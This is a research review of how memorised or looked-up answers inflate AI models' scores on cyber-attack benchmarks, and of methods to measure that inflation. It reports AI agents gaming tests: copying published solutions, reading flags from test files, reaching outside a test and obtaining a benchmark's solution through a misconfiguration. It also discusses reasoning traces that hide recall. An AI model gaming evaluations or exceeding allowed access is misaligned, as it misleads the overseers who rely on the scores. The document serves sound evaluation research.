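Six models were tested on 61 of the cases. Their average success rate at exploiting the contracts was 41% on the rebuilt originals and 46% on versions with two such changes. The rate rose for four models and fell for two, and the 95% interval for each model's difference included zero. Blocking the documented attack therefore did not clearly lower the scores.

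The models still made use of published attacks. They had internet access throughout, and across all task types the share of tasks they solved by copying online answers fell from 23.2% to 13.9% after the changes. On the changed exploit tasks, they copied a public answer in 55 sessions and succeeded in 31 of them, sometimes after revising the answer. So a score can stay level because a model adapts what it remembers or finds.

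Peng and colleagues also measured how much a published solution helps by giving it to two of the models. Their success at exploiting the contracts rose from 52% to 85% on the rebuilt originals, but only from 62% to 72% on the versions with two changes. The changes therefore reduced the gain from about 34 points to 10. The solution improved success at repairing the contracts by 21 points both before and after the changes, because the flaw was the same and the old repair often still worked. A full counterfactual replica would also remove the flaw, so remembering it would no longer help.

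The test contracts came in groups of 2 to 22, which is very different from a company network. For example, the results do not show how a model would behave in the Equifax replica if an evaluator patched Struts and opened another service.

### Subtracting the added difficulty

Changing a scenario can make it much harder for reasons unrelated to memory. Wan kept the flaw in each scenario the same but added steps before it, such as preparing a draft request before submitting it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 7 of the 9 scenarios without the extra steps and none when most of those steps were added.

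In a larger test, three models together succeeded in 12 of 90 attempts when they had only the server's list of functions, and in 76 of 90 when Wan also explained the required steps. The models could exploit most of the flaws but usually could not work out how to reach them. An evaluator who saw only the fall from 7 to 0 might have concluded that the models failed because they could no longer rely on recall.

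To correct for this, an evaluator can make the same kind of change to incidents the model cannot have seen, and subtract the drop on those:

inflation removed by the change = drop on known incidents − drop on unseen incidents

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the change moves the passwords to a different machine:

| | Original | Changed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 breaches from before the training cutoff | 60% | 42% | 18 points |
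| 100 breaches from after the training cutoff | 50% | 39% | 11 points |

The later breaches were not in the model's training data, so its 11-point drop on them must come from added difficulty. Subtracting 11 from the 18-point drop on the earlier breaches leaves 7 points for recall. Without this correction, the evaluator would have reported 18 points of inflation instead of 7.

Comparing the two groups by date alone would have given an estimate of 10 points, the difference between 60% and 50%. After the change, the groups still differ by 3 points, at 42% and 39%. The newer breaches may be slightly harder, or the model may still benefit from remembering details that the change left intact, such as the flaw. The 7 points are therefore an estimate of the recall that this particular change disrupted, and the total inflation could be higher.

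This is difference-in-differences again, but it compares two versions of each breach instead of two models. It assumes the change makes both groups harder by the same amount, and it still needs many new incidents. With 100 breaches in each group, the margin of error around the 7 points would be about 10 points even if the change never turned a failure into a success.

An evaluator without enough new incidents could compare two changes of similar size, one that breaks the documented attack and one that does not. Peng and colleagues included a version with changes outside the attack's path, where the documented attack still worked. The six models exploited 45% of these contracts and 46% of the contracts with two changes that blocked the attack, so there is again no sign that blocking it lowered the score. The comparison is imperfect because new requirements on the attack's path may affect difficulty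 differently from changes elsewhere.

### Telling the model not to use what it remembers

The simplest test changes only the instructions. *CTFusion* reports such an experiment on 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with three attempts per model on each challenge. In one condition, the prompt also included the instructions "Do not use any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment" and to rely on the model's own reasoning instead.

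With the added instruction, GPT-4.1 solved 17 challenges instead of 26, and Gemini solved 18 instead of 23. Their combined total fell from 49 to 35 out of 360, a relative drop of 29%. *CTFusion* attributes a significant portion of the original success to contamination.

The statistical evidence is weaker than that suggests. If the two conditions were independent samples, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten (p = 0.10). But both conditions used the same challenges, so they are not independent, and a paired test could give a very different result. The p-value would be about 0.0001 if all 35 successes were among the original 49, but much higher if the models also solved many challenges under the instruction that they had not solved originally.

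The instruction's effect on the models is also unclear. The researchers wanted to allow ordinary security knowledge, but "any pre-trained knowledge" could cover everything a model learned in training about encryption or web servers. A model that took the wording literally might avoid standard techniques, which would make the drop larger than the inflation. But a model cannot erase a write-up from its memory on request and may be unable to identify where an idea came from, so it could keep using the write-up. The drop would then be smaller than the inflation.

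The same correction would help here. The researchers could test the instruction on challenges with no published solutions, taken from the live competitions that *CTFusion* also uses. If scores fell there too, the instruction must have suppressed something other than memories of those challenges.

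## Comparing public tasks with unpublished and newly written ones

Changing the details of a known breach still leaves the model with part of what it remembers. An evaluator can avoid this by using tasks that have no published account at all, either because somebody has just written them or because their owner has kept them secret. The evaluator then compares the model's scores on the two kinds of task:

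gap = success rate on public tasks − success rate on unpublished tasks

A secret task is new to every model, so the method doesn't depend on uncertain training cutoffs. But the two sets contain different tasks, and the unpublished ones may be harder:

gap = inflation + difference in difficulty

Suppose a model breaks into 60% of networks rebuilt from postmortems and 40% of newly invented ones. The evaluator sees only the 20-point gap and can't tell from it how much is due to recall. If the model would have broken into 50% of the rebuilt networks without having seen the postmortems in training, recall accounts for 10 points of the gap and the difference in difficulty accounts for the other 10.

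The clearest measurements of such a gap come from CTFs and from searches for flaws in source code, not from rebuilt breaches.

### Hacking competitions that are still running

New challenges in a CTF competition have no public write-ups while the competition is running. *CTFusion* reports how AI agents did in five online competitions in July and August 2025.

The researchers had to test several agents without disrupting the competition for human teams. A separate account for each agent would have filled the scoreboard with extra teams. With a shared account, every agent would have seen a challenge marked as solved once one of them solved it. The researchers therefore put a relay program between the agents and the competition's server, which made all the agents look like one team to the organisers. The relay kept a separate record for each agent, passed on only the first correct flag for each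 challenge, and checked later submissions itself.

The researchers tested three models, each with two kinds of agent software. Every pairing had three attempts at each of 176 live challenges, with a limit of about $3 per attempt. The same pairings also attempted 180 older challenges from NYU CTF Bench.

| Model | Agent software | Live competitions | NYU CTF Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 9.7% | 19.4% |
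| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 5.1% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 6.8% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 5.7% | 12.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 5.1% | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 5.1% | 10.6% |
| Average | | 6.3% | 14.4% |

Every pairing did at least twice as well on the public challenges. The average gap is 8 points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 14 under the cautious assumption that all six pairings succeed and fail on the same challenges. If recall caused the whole gap, it would account for more than half of the public score.

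The researchers did not match the two sets for difficulty, but they compared them using weights from CTFtime, a website that rates competitions based on participation, results and players' votes. The live competitions had an average weight of 39.6 and the older ones 31.6, so the live challenges may have been somewhat harder. But a weight describes a whole competition, not its individual challenges, and the weights of the five live competitions ranged from 24 to 69. The researchers conclude that they cannot separate the effects of difficulty and contamination.

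The share of human teams that solved each challenge would be a better guide to its difficulty. The original competitors faced the NYU challenges before anyone had published solutions, so write-ups did not inflate their results. An evaluator could pair each old challenge with a live one that a similar share of teams solved. But teams in 2025 could use AI, which would make the live challenges look easier than they were and lead the evaluator to overestimate the inflation.

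The public and live challenges ranked the three models in the same order. This only weakly supports using public challenges to compare models, because two random rankings of three models match one time in six.

All three models were old by the time the paper appeared in 2026, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was no longer available for the follow-up experiment, in which the researchers told models not to use memory. Current models can solve many more challenges without help, which leaves less room for recall to raise their scores, but they may also have memorized more write-ups. The two-to-one ratio is therefore a poor guide to how inflated their scores are.

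### Flaws that a company never published

In *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?*, Dozono, Engesser and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich and the software company CQSE made a similar comparison with real vulnerabilities. They used 100 known flaws from open-source Java projects and 35 from Teamscale, a CQSE product whose source code is not public. Security experts had confirmed each Teamscale flaw and programmers had fixed it, but CQSE had never listed any of them in the CVE catalogue.

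For each flaw, the researchers gave five models from 2024 and early 2025 the unfixed versions of the files that programmers had changed to fix it. The models had to name the faulty methods (named blocks of code). The researchers counted a flaw as found if the model named at least one method that the programmers had changed.

On average, the models found 67% of the public flaws and 45% of the private ones. Their precision, the share of their reports that matched the real fix, fell from 56% to 34%. The F1 score, which combines the two measures, fell by about 20 points. The drop in precision was statistically significant for four of the five models.

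These results are consistent with models recalling the public flaws, but the private flaws also differed in other ways. They all came from one product, so they may be unusual. In the public set, every access-control flaw involved path traversal, in which an attacker uses a specially written file path to reach a forbidden folder. The researchers sorted the private flaws only into broad categories, so the access-control flaws among them may have included other kinds, such as missing permission checks. Access-control flaws made up 25 of the 35 private flaws but 46 of the 100 public ones. The average F1 score also fell further on them (27 points) than on the other category, injection flaws (16 points).

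The models' training data probably also included the open-source code, and familiarity with that code could widen the gap even if the data included no reports of its flaws.

Dozono and colleagues also compared public flaws from before 2023 with those from 2023 onwards. F1 scores fell by an average of 13 points, but only two models had any significant drops, and the researchers call the result inconclusive. The split is a poor test of recall because all but one of the 19 later flaws entered the CVE catalogue in 2023, while the models' training cutoffs ranged from October 2023 to October 2024.

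Nearly all the later flaws were public before the two Claude models' training cutoffs in 2024, but the models' F1 scores still fell by 11 and 5 points on those flaws. The newer flaws may have been harder or less widely discussed, or the drops may be due to chance. Part of the 20-point gap between public and private flaws could have similar causes.

### Flaws that nobody had reported

Besides replaying past thefts, Xiao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 look for flaws in 2,849 smart contracts that had no known ones. They chose these from 9.4 million contracts deployed on one blockchain between April and October 2025, keeping those that ran a standard type of token, had recent trades and public source code, and had at least $1,000 available for trading. Each model had one attempt per contract, on a simulated copy of the blockchain.

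Both models found the same two flaws and wrote exploits worth $3,694 in total. In one contract, a function that was supposed to estimate a user's reward also credited the user with tokens each time it ran, because the developers had forgotten to mark it as read-only. In the other, a service for launching tokens did not check who was collecting the trading fees, so anyone could claim them.

The models must have found these flaws without a postmortem, because none existed. Their training data may have described similar mistakes in other contracts, but applying that knowledge to new code is ordinary expertise.

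The flaws the models found are little help in estimating how much contamination inflates scores, because nobody knows how many of the 2,849 contracts had an exploitable flaw. The models may have found every flaw or only a small fraction, so there is no success rate to compare with their results on past thefts. The agreement between the models is weak evidence that few other flaws existed, because models with similar training could easily find the same simple flaws and miss the same difficult ones.

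Such sweeps would also be an expensive way to build a test. GPT-5's sweep cost $3,476, or $1,738 per flaw. An evaluator would need 390 flaws to reliably detect a fall from 55% to 45%, which would cost about $680,000 at that price. The test would also contain only flaws that GPT-5 can find, so it could not measure how often GPT-5 fails.

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai et al., 2026) combines published and unpublished flaws in the same software. Its web test has 110 flaws in 15 real applications: 56 public, 18 previously unknown and 36 planted by the researchers. WordPress, for example, has some of each. An evaluator could compare success on public and unknown flaws within the same application, which would remove some of the differences that complicate the Teamscale comparison. The best system, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex, solved an average of 16.1% of the 110 flaws.

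Even this comparison would need care. Some of the "public" flaws were unknown until the researchers reported them, and although developers have since fixed them, they still have no published exploit. The planted flaws are deliberately hard to reach, so a low score on them would not be evidence that a model had recalled the others. With 18 unknown flaws, the comparison could reveal only a very large difference.

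According to noze's article *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench, a public test of exploit writing, with vulnerabilities reported in the previous three months. The model GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original test and 39.0% on the rebuilt one. This 61-point gap is much larger than the others, but OpenAI rebuilt the test because the original had become too easy to distinguish between models, so the newer vulnerabilities may be much harder.

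Evaluators can't rely on difficulty labels to correct for this. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports results on FrontierCyber, a test that requires models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% of the "Easy" challenges, 15% of the "Medium" ones and 17% of the "Hard" ones. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63%, 30% and 39%, so it also did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Published solutions can't explain the improvement between the two models, so the test is still useful for measuring progress.

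### The UK institute's private networks

The UK AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges that it does not release. One of these, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

The AI Security Institute has since built harder ranges, the hardest of which is Zero Energy. In December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had compromised Zero Energy in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

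Zero Energy is the network of a fictional company, so no victim or investigator has written a postmortem of a breach there. Its designers also did not plant a way in, so there was no official solution to leak. A model that had seen the network's plans would know the layout but would still have to find an attack path. It could use what it remembered about flaws in the network's software, as a human attacker would.

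The institute switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. These conditions made the attack easier, but they aren't evidence that the models had seen it before.

The result is strong evidence that current models can break into a well-protected network without relying on a memorized account of the attack. It does not show how much memorization inflates their scores elsewhere, because Zero Energy has no public counterpart of similar difficulty. It also comes from a single network, and the models' success rate on others could be very different.

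### Networks assembled by software

Experts spent five months building Zero Energy, which is a long time for one test, according to Faisal. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically assembles networks from software with known vulnerabilities.

The system first has an AI model attack each piece of vulnerable software separately. It records the access each attack requires and the access it gives, such as the ability to read files or run commands. It then combines three vulnerabilities into a route through a network, so that each step gives the attacker the access the next one requires. Finally, a model with instructions for the individual exploits tries the whole route. The system keeps the network only if this attack succeeds.

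It produced 1,148 working networks from 239 vulnerabilities. These contain only 287 different attack routes, because each route appears in four networks of different sizes. A first attempt to set up and attack a candidate network took 16 minutes on average.

No postmortem describes the new combinations of vulnerabilities, so a model cannot remember the order of steps. But the vulnerabilities themselves come from public collections and date from 2010 to 2026, so a model may well remember them and how to exploit them. Jiang and colleagues withheld their exploit instructions and the secret values that prove success. This prevents a model from finding them during the test but does not affect what it learned in training.

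The best model, Kimi K3, completed 15.4% of the attacks when it had only the starting address and the goal. A map of the network raised this to 20.1%. When the researchers also listed the services, the CVE number of each flaw and any passwords the model needed, success rose to 55.7%. They acknowledge that the model's familiarity with the vulnerabilities may explain part of the increase. The extra information also left the model with much less to search for, so the increase does not measure recall.

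An evaluator could separate the two effects by describing each flaw in full in every run but giving its CVE number in only half of them. If the model did better with the number, it was probably using it to retrieve memorized information. An evaluator could also build one group of networks with the same layouts as the rest, but using only vulnerabilities that became public after the training cutoff.

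When given the most information, Kimi K3 took over the first machine in 73.8% of attempts and completed the attack in about three-quarters of those cases. Remembering a documented route can't explain that success, though the map and the list of flaws left the model fewer choices than an intruder would normally face.

### What private tests cost

Outsiders cannot check a private test for mistakes. *CTFusion* reports that 21 of the 210 challenges in NYU CTF Bench had missing files or set-ups that did not work locally. The researchers could find these problems because the set is public. Generated tests contain errors too. Jiang and colleagues checked 150 of their networks and found that the recorded vulnerability details were correct in 142. Readers depend on a private test's owner to find and report such faults, as they did with the set-up error in Zero Energy.

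As a compromise, Dozono and colleagues keep the Teamscale flaws off the internet but will share them with individual research groups. Each additional copy makes a leak more likely. Even the original test sent private code to the model developers' servers, though the researchers used only models from developers that had contracts with CQSE. The owner of a private test could also publish it after retiring it, so that outsiders could at least check the old results.

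Private tests can also stop being useful, for example when models become too good for them. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer". Once two models succeed in every run, the test can't show which is better or whether recall helped either of them.

The answers also gradually become public. Later models can learn from a detailed report of how a model broke into a private network. Liu and colleagues have released their complete dataset, including the flaws that were unknown when they built it. Jiang and colleagues plan controlled releases of thousands of recorded attacks on their networks, partly to help train future models. Live CTF challenges lose their protection within days, so an evaluator must use different ones to test next year's model. Any change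 in the score may then come from the challenges instead of the model.

Invented networks also lack the main advantage of a rebuilt breach, which is that the attack worked against a real victim. Each RangeFactory network has a single line of three vulnerable machines and none of the Windows domains or cloud accounts that many companies use. A model could do well on these networks and still fail in a company where years of small mistakes have left passwords and forgotten servers in unexpected places.

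The Teamscale flaws avoid this problem because they were real, unpublished mistakes in a commercial product. The equivalent for a whole network would be a breach that the victim never disclosed. A security firm that had investigated one could recreate the breach, with the victim's permission, and pair it with a public breach that used a similar attack. The firm could check that the two were equally hard by timing human testers who had never read about either.

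## Reading transcripts to see where an answer came from

Few evaluators have an undisclosed breach to rebuild, and most have too few public ones for the comparisons described so far. They can still examine each success separately by reading its transcript, which is the full record of a model's actions, outputs and written reasoning in one test run. If the model uses a long, random password that no earlier output contained, the password must have come from somewhere other than the target.

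Most published transcript reviews cover CTFs and single software flaws, so their percentages are only a rough guide to rebuilt breaches.

### Where a correct answer can come from

In the Harrow Freight replica, the model succeeds by submitting the secret string the evaluator planted among the payroll records. A reviewer can sort the successes by how the model got the string.

| Origin | What the transcript would contain |
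|---|---|
| Worked out from the target | The model attacks the portal, reaches the payroll database, and the string then appears in the output |
| Recalled | The string appears in the model's reasoning before any output contains it |
| Looked up | The string appears in a web page or a leftover solution file that the model opened |
| Guessed | The model submits plausible strings until one works |
| Unintended route | The model reaches the database through a flaw that the evaluator did not know about |

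An unintended route may take as much skill as the intended one, so it does not necessarily indicate contamination. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) separates passes that a model did not earn from those in which it also knowingly exploited the test or misrepresented its work. Intent matters for judging a model's honesty but not for measuring inflation, because a flag raises the score equally whether the model remembered it or searched for it.

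### Tracing 1,056 recovered flags

Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, traced where each flag came from with a system called CTF-ABACUS. They ran six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 240 challenges from four public benchmarks, for a total of 1,435 attempts. Each attempt had a spending limit of $3.

The system splits a transcript into steps, each with an action and the output that followed. An AI judge labels every step with an attack phase, such as information gathering or exploitation, and the technique used. The system then finds the first step that actually attacks the target and the first appearance of the flag. If the flag appears in the target's output after an attack, the system counts the success as genuine. If it appears there with no earlier attack, the system labels the success an undemonstrated exploit.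 Flags from outside sources count as looked up, and people classify any flag that appeared only in the model's reasoning.

Two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, judged every transcript separately, to guard against a judge favouring models from its own developer. Security researchers also reviewed 92 cases without seeing the models' labels, and agreed with 93.5% of the "genuine" labels and 86.7% of the "undemonstrated" ones.

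The models recovered 1,056 flags. The breakdown below uses the Claude judge's labels, with some counts calculated from the published percentages and totals.

| Origin of the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Target, after an observed attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| Target, with no observed attack | 151 | 14.3% |
| Worked out in the model's reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| Recalled | 9 | 0.9% |
| Looked up | 8 | 0.8% |
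| Leaked in the run's context, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

If the human reviewers' disagreement rates held for all the flags, the reviewers would reject about 50 of the 770 genuine successes and accept about 20 of the 151 undemonstrated ones. The genuine share would then fall only from 73% to about 70%.

The nine recalled flags account for 0.9% of the 1,056 successes. They are among the 127 flags that first appeared in a model's reasoning. Most of those 127 were legitimate, since a model can sometimes work out a flag without running a program, for example by decoding a short message.

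One of the clearest cases of recall came from DeepSeek V4 Pro. It could not download the program it was supposed to examine, found only empty files and ran nothing. It then called the challenge "well-known" and produced the correct flag.

Depending on the benchmark, 62% to 87% of flags had an observed attack behind them. The share was lowest on Cybench, where the models also recovered the fewest flags, so a hard benchmark can still have shortcuts.

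Counting only observed attacks lowered every model's score by 17 to 23 percentage points. Milner and colleagues report these figures as percentages, but their totals fit percentage points. Across 1,388 usable attempts, the models recovered a flag in 76% and did so through an observed attack in 55%. About 8 points of the drop between these two rates come from rejecting flags that models had worked out in their reasoning, a rule that seems too strict. Another 11 points come from flags that the target exposed without an attack. Recall and lookup together account for only about 1 point.

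Evaluators can't fix the problem by deleting a few bad challenges. At least one model recovered the flag in 196 of the challenges, and in 40% of these, some recoveries were supported by an observed attack and others were not. Searching the transcripts for suspicious commands does little to separate the two. Milner and colleagues' search matched 28% of the supported recoveries and 29% of the unsupported ones. The same command can be part of a proper analysis in one run and reveal an exposed flag in another.

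### Recall that looks like a real attack

The 0.9% covers only recall of the final answer. A model that remembers the method from a write-up and carries it out still attacks the target before getting the flag, so CTF-ABACUS counts the success as genuine. It would also count Claude Sonnet 4.5's success on the Equifax replica as genuine, although the model named the flaw from memory. Any of the 770 successes counted as genuine could therefore have depended on a remembered flaw, exploit or order of steps.

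Even when a model has memorized a flag, its transcript may contain no sign of this, because the model may still solve the challenge in the normal way. Claude Opus 4.7 recited some picoCTF flags in Benkraouda and colleagues' test, and one of the benchmarks that Milner and colleagues used, InterCode, also consists of picoCTF challenges.

This blind spot is more serious for a rebuilt breach. The evaluator has just invented the planted string, so the model can hardly recall it. The model could usefully remember only the flaw, the exploit or the route, and this kind of review does not detect that. A review of 20 rebuilt breaches could find no recalled answers even if the model remembered the postmortem of every one.

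A reviewer can look for earlier signs by comparing each action with what the model had seen up to that point. If the model tries to log in to Harrow's backup server before it has scanned the network or read the settings file, it may be following the postmortem. Mistakes can be even stronger evidence. Suppose the original backup account had an unusual name and the evaluator changed it in the replica. A model that tries the old name must have got it from somewhere else, because the replica doesn't contain it.

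### Answers found during the test

Lookup is easier to detect, because the model has to run a search or open a page. *CTFusion* added web search to an existing agent and tested it on 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench. The agent's average success rate across three models rose from 12.6% (68 of 540) to 24.1% (130 of 540).

The logs contained 71 lookup attempts. In 63 the agent copied a flag from an outside source, and in the other 8 it used a published write-up. These lookups could account for all 62 extra successes, but the agent may have looked up some answers it could have found itself. Searching for general techniques could also have helped, as it helps human competitors. The agent was designed to begin every challenge with a web search, so the result does not show how often agents would look for answers unprompted.

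CAISI found far fewer cases when it searched its older logs with an AI review tool and had people confirm the results. On Cybench's 40 challenges, GPT-5 succeeded three times by finding the flag or a walkthrough online, and o3 did so once. Every model tried to guess a flag on at least one challenge, but no guess was correct. CAISI warns that its tool may have missed some cases.

Newer models with web access looked up answers much more often. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 23 Cybench challenges without telling them not to look for solutions. The models passed 210 of 506 attempts (41.5%), but 78 of those passes involved cheating, which the researchers defined as searching for a published solution or looking for the flag in the test's own files. Counting those passes as failures lowers the success rate to 26.1%.

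The researchers used an AI judge to read every transcript, but found that it missed evidence in those with more than 100 messages, and the average transcript had about 111. They therefore added a program that searched for suspicious commands, had the judge reconsider any disagreements, and gave the unresolved cases to a person. They also define cheating broadly, counting a pass as cheated if the transcript contains any attempt to cheat, even one that may not have helped.

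The 15-point gap between the two rates overstates how much lookup inflated the results. When Kouremetis and colleagues warned the same models that cheating would mean automatic failure, clean passes rose from 132 to 174, so the models could evidently solve many of the challenges they had previously looked up. Claude Opus 4.8 originally passed 19 challenges, 11 of them with signs of cheating. After a milder instruction not to cheat, it passed 20 with no such signs.

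If the 174 clean passes represent what the models could do without looking anything up, the estimate becomes:

inflation from lookup = (210 − 174) ÷ 506 = 7 percentage points

This figure is rough because each model attempted each challenge only once. The harsher warning may also have discouraged some legitimate work, since Opus 4.8 passed only 14 challenges under it. Models that stopped searching could still have remembered the write-ups, so the 7 points do not include inflation from training contamination.

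Restricting web access does not always prevent models from looking up answers. In July 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI models had reached outside a cyber test for information that would help them pass. The following month, *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 had obtained a benchmark's published solution during a test.

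### Checking which flaw the model used

A model can also succeed without using the flaw that the evaluator meant to test. In one of CAISI's CVE-Bench tasks, GPT-4o was supposed to send a crafted request that would put the server into an endless loop. Instead, it sent so much random data that the server stopped responding, and the scoring program counted this as a success. Recall of the CVE entry could not have inflated that result, because the model never used the flaw.

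*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) uses AI judges to catch such cases. The benchmark contains 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel, and V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine). The model gets an input that triggers the flaw and must turn it into an exploit that runs unauthorized code and retrieves a flag. The environment generates the flag, so the model cannot have memorized it. The judges read the transcript and the exploit to decide whether the model used the intended flaw.

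To check the judges, two of the researchers labelled a sample of successful runs and agreed on a verdict for 58. A judge based on GPT-5.5 matched them on all 58, and one based on Claude Opus 4.6 matched them on 56. In both errors, the Claude judge accepted an exploit for an unrelated flaw. The two judges agreed on 294 of 313 successful runs, and people settled the other 19. Only the Claude judge assessed the runs Anthropic conducted, which included all the Claude Mythos Preview runs.

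| Model | Flags captured | With the intended flaw | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% |

When Wang, Schiller and colleagues read some of the other successful runs, they usually found that the model had come across a more useful flaw nearby while studying the one it was given. This takes skill, but they add that models may already know about flaws in older versions of the software, so recall could also explain some of these successes.

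Whether such a success should count depends on what the test is for, as with prior knowledge of a CVE. Exploiting any flaw in Harrow's outdated product is enough if the test is of breaking into Harrow's network, but not if it is of exploiting the upload flaw.

The judges are also supposed to reject runs that merely reproduce a known public exploit. But the researchers who checked the judges labelled only whether each exploit triggered the intended flaw, so the matches on 58 and 56 cases do not show that the judges can recognize a memorized exploit that triggers the intended flaw.

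### An old flaw and an unpublished method

An expert can test for recall by comparing a model's exploit with the published ones. The best example is *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), which tested models on 41 known flaws in V8 and gave them the patch that fixed each one. In the main test, Mythos Preview ran its own code on the target for 18 of the 41.

Mythos Preview exploited CVE-2023-6702, a flaw that already had publicly known exploits. KAIST's *From the Vulnerability to the Victory*, a talk abstract, describes an earlier exploit that a Google reward programme accepted. According to Cheng and colleagues, the public exploits for this flaw worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview's worked almost every time.

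Lee had privately discussed the same plan of attack with the original exploit's author, and they had dismissed it as too complex. In a statement that Cheng and colleagues quote, he writes that Mythos Preview carried out the plan "without any publicly available information on this specific exploit technique".

The model may well have remembered the flaw and the earlier exploit, but if Lee is right, it must have worked out the new method itself. His judgement is credible because he knows this kind of exploit well, though he could have missed an obscure description of the method. This is also a single case that the researchers chose because it was impressive, so it does not show how often the model's other exploits relied on memory.

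Lee and Brumley make no such claim about the rest of their results. They observed models using remembered types of flaw and exploit techniques, much as human researchers do, and say they have not proved that memorization was absent. Their scoring program runs each exploit several times, with a different memory layout each time. None of the 429 exploits that contained fixed memory addresses earned credit for them. Changing the layout stops a model from earning credit with an address copied from a write-up, but a remembered technique would still work.

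The benchmark's prompt makes recall harder to spot by telling every model that it has no prior knowledge of any vulnerability and must ignore what it thinks it knows about a CVE. A model could follow this instruction by leaving its memories out of its written reasoning while still using them. A transcript that never mentions a published exploit is therefore very weak evidence that the model did not remember one.

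### Whether the written reasoning reveals recall

A model's written reasoning is more useful for confirming recall than for ruling it out. If the model gives a correct, specific detail that nothing in the task could have revealed, it probably remembered that detail. But a model may also start from a remembered answer and write reasoning that looks like an original solution.

*LogitTrace* (2025) describes a question-answering test in which a model received only a few keywords from a question but still gave the right answer, with a full step-by-step explanation. The keywords alone were probably not enough to work out the answer, so the model seems to have recalled it and written an explanation to match.

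*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a study of school mathematics, reports that models trained on solutions swapped between unrelated problems still answered 82% of familiar kinds of problem correctly, although they never wrote a valid solution. The result shows that a reader cannot safely treat the written steps as a record of how a model reached its answer. It does not show that the models had memorized the answers, because they may have done useful reasoning internally.

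One way around the problem is to make the model answer immediately, without reasoning. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this with mathematics questions, comparing models' accuracy on the published questions with their accuracy on reworded versions that had different numbers. A model that has memorized the published answers does much better on the original questions when it can't reason, but with time to reason it may solve both kinds, which hides the memorization. The gap in accuracy widened as the researchers removed more of the reasoning.

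No model can break into a network in a single answer, but an evaluator could ask for one decision at a time. After the model's first scan of the Harrow replica, the evaluator could pause the run and ask the model to say immediately which machine holds the backup password. The evaluator would ask the same question in a version where the password is on a different but equally likely machine. If the model usually names the original machine in both versions, it probably remembers the postmortem.

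## What inflated scores do to estimates of offensive uplift

Governments and AI developers often want benchmark scores in order to judge how much more damage attackers could do if they had a particular model. Researchers call this offensive uplift, and measuring it takes a comparison:

uplift = attackers' success rate with the model − their success rate without it

Uplift is how much better attackers do with the model than with only their usual resources, such as search engines and ordinary hacking tools. A model could complete 90% of a test and provide almost no uplift to experts who would have completed 88% without it. Another model could do badly alone but greatly help a person who steers it.

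A model scores higher when it recalls a published account of the incident. How that recall affects uplift depends partly on whether attackers without the model could have read the same account.

### From a test score to an estimate of harm

The most explicit attempt to turn scores into uplift comes from Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, as a product of four factors:

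expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

AI could raise the chance that an attack succeeds (efficacy uplift), the number of attacks (volume uplift), or the size and defences of the victims that attackers can take on (target uplift). Murray and colleagues first estimated the four factors assuming AI gives attackers no real help. They then estimated how AI changes those factors using two public benchmarks, Cybench (40 CTF challenges) and BountyBench (40 real flaws from programmes that pay researchers to report them).

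They ordered each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and treated the hardest task a model could solve as a sign of its overall ability. Nine security experts then estimated how AI at each level would change the factors for ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight kinds of attack, language models simulated the experts. The AI of the time raised the estimated harm for seven of the nine kinds of attack.

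Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers and acknowledge that no objective data links a benchmark score to uplift. They discuss 20 limitations of their method, but contamination is not among them.

Contamination could distort estimates of uplift more than it distorts the benchmark score. A model that remembers the solution to one hard CTF gains only 2.5 percentage points on Cybench, but that one solution could make it appear much more capable. Murray and colleagues make an approximate adjustment for models that solve tasks out of order, which may reduce this effect. Any remaining error can also compound, because expected harm is the product of four factors that all depend on the benchmarks. If an inflated score led the experts to set each factor 10% too high, the expected harm would be 46% too high.

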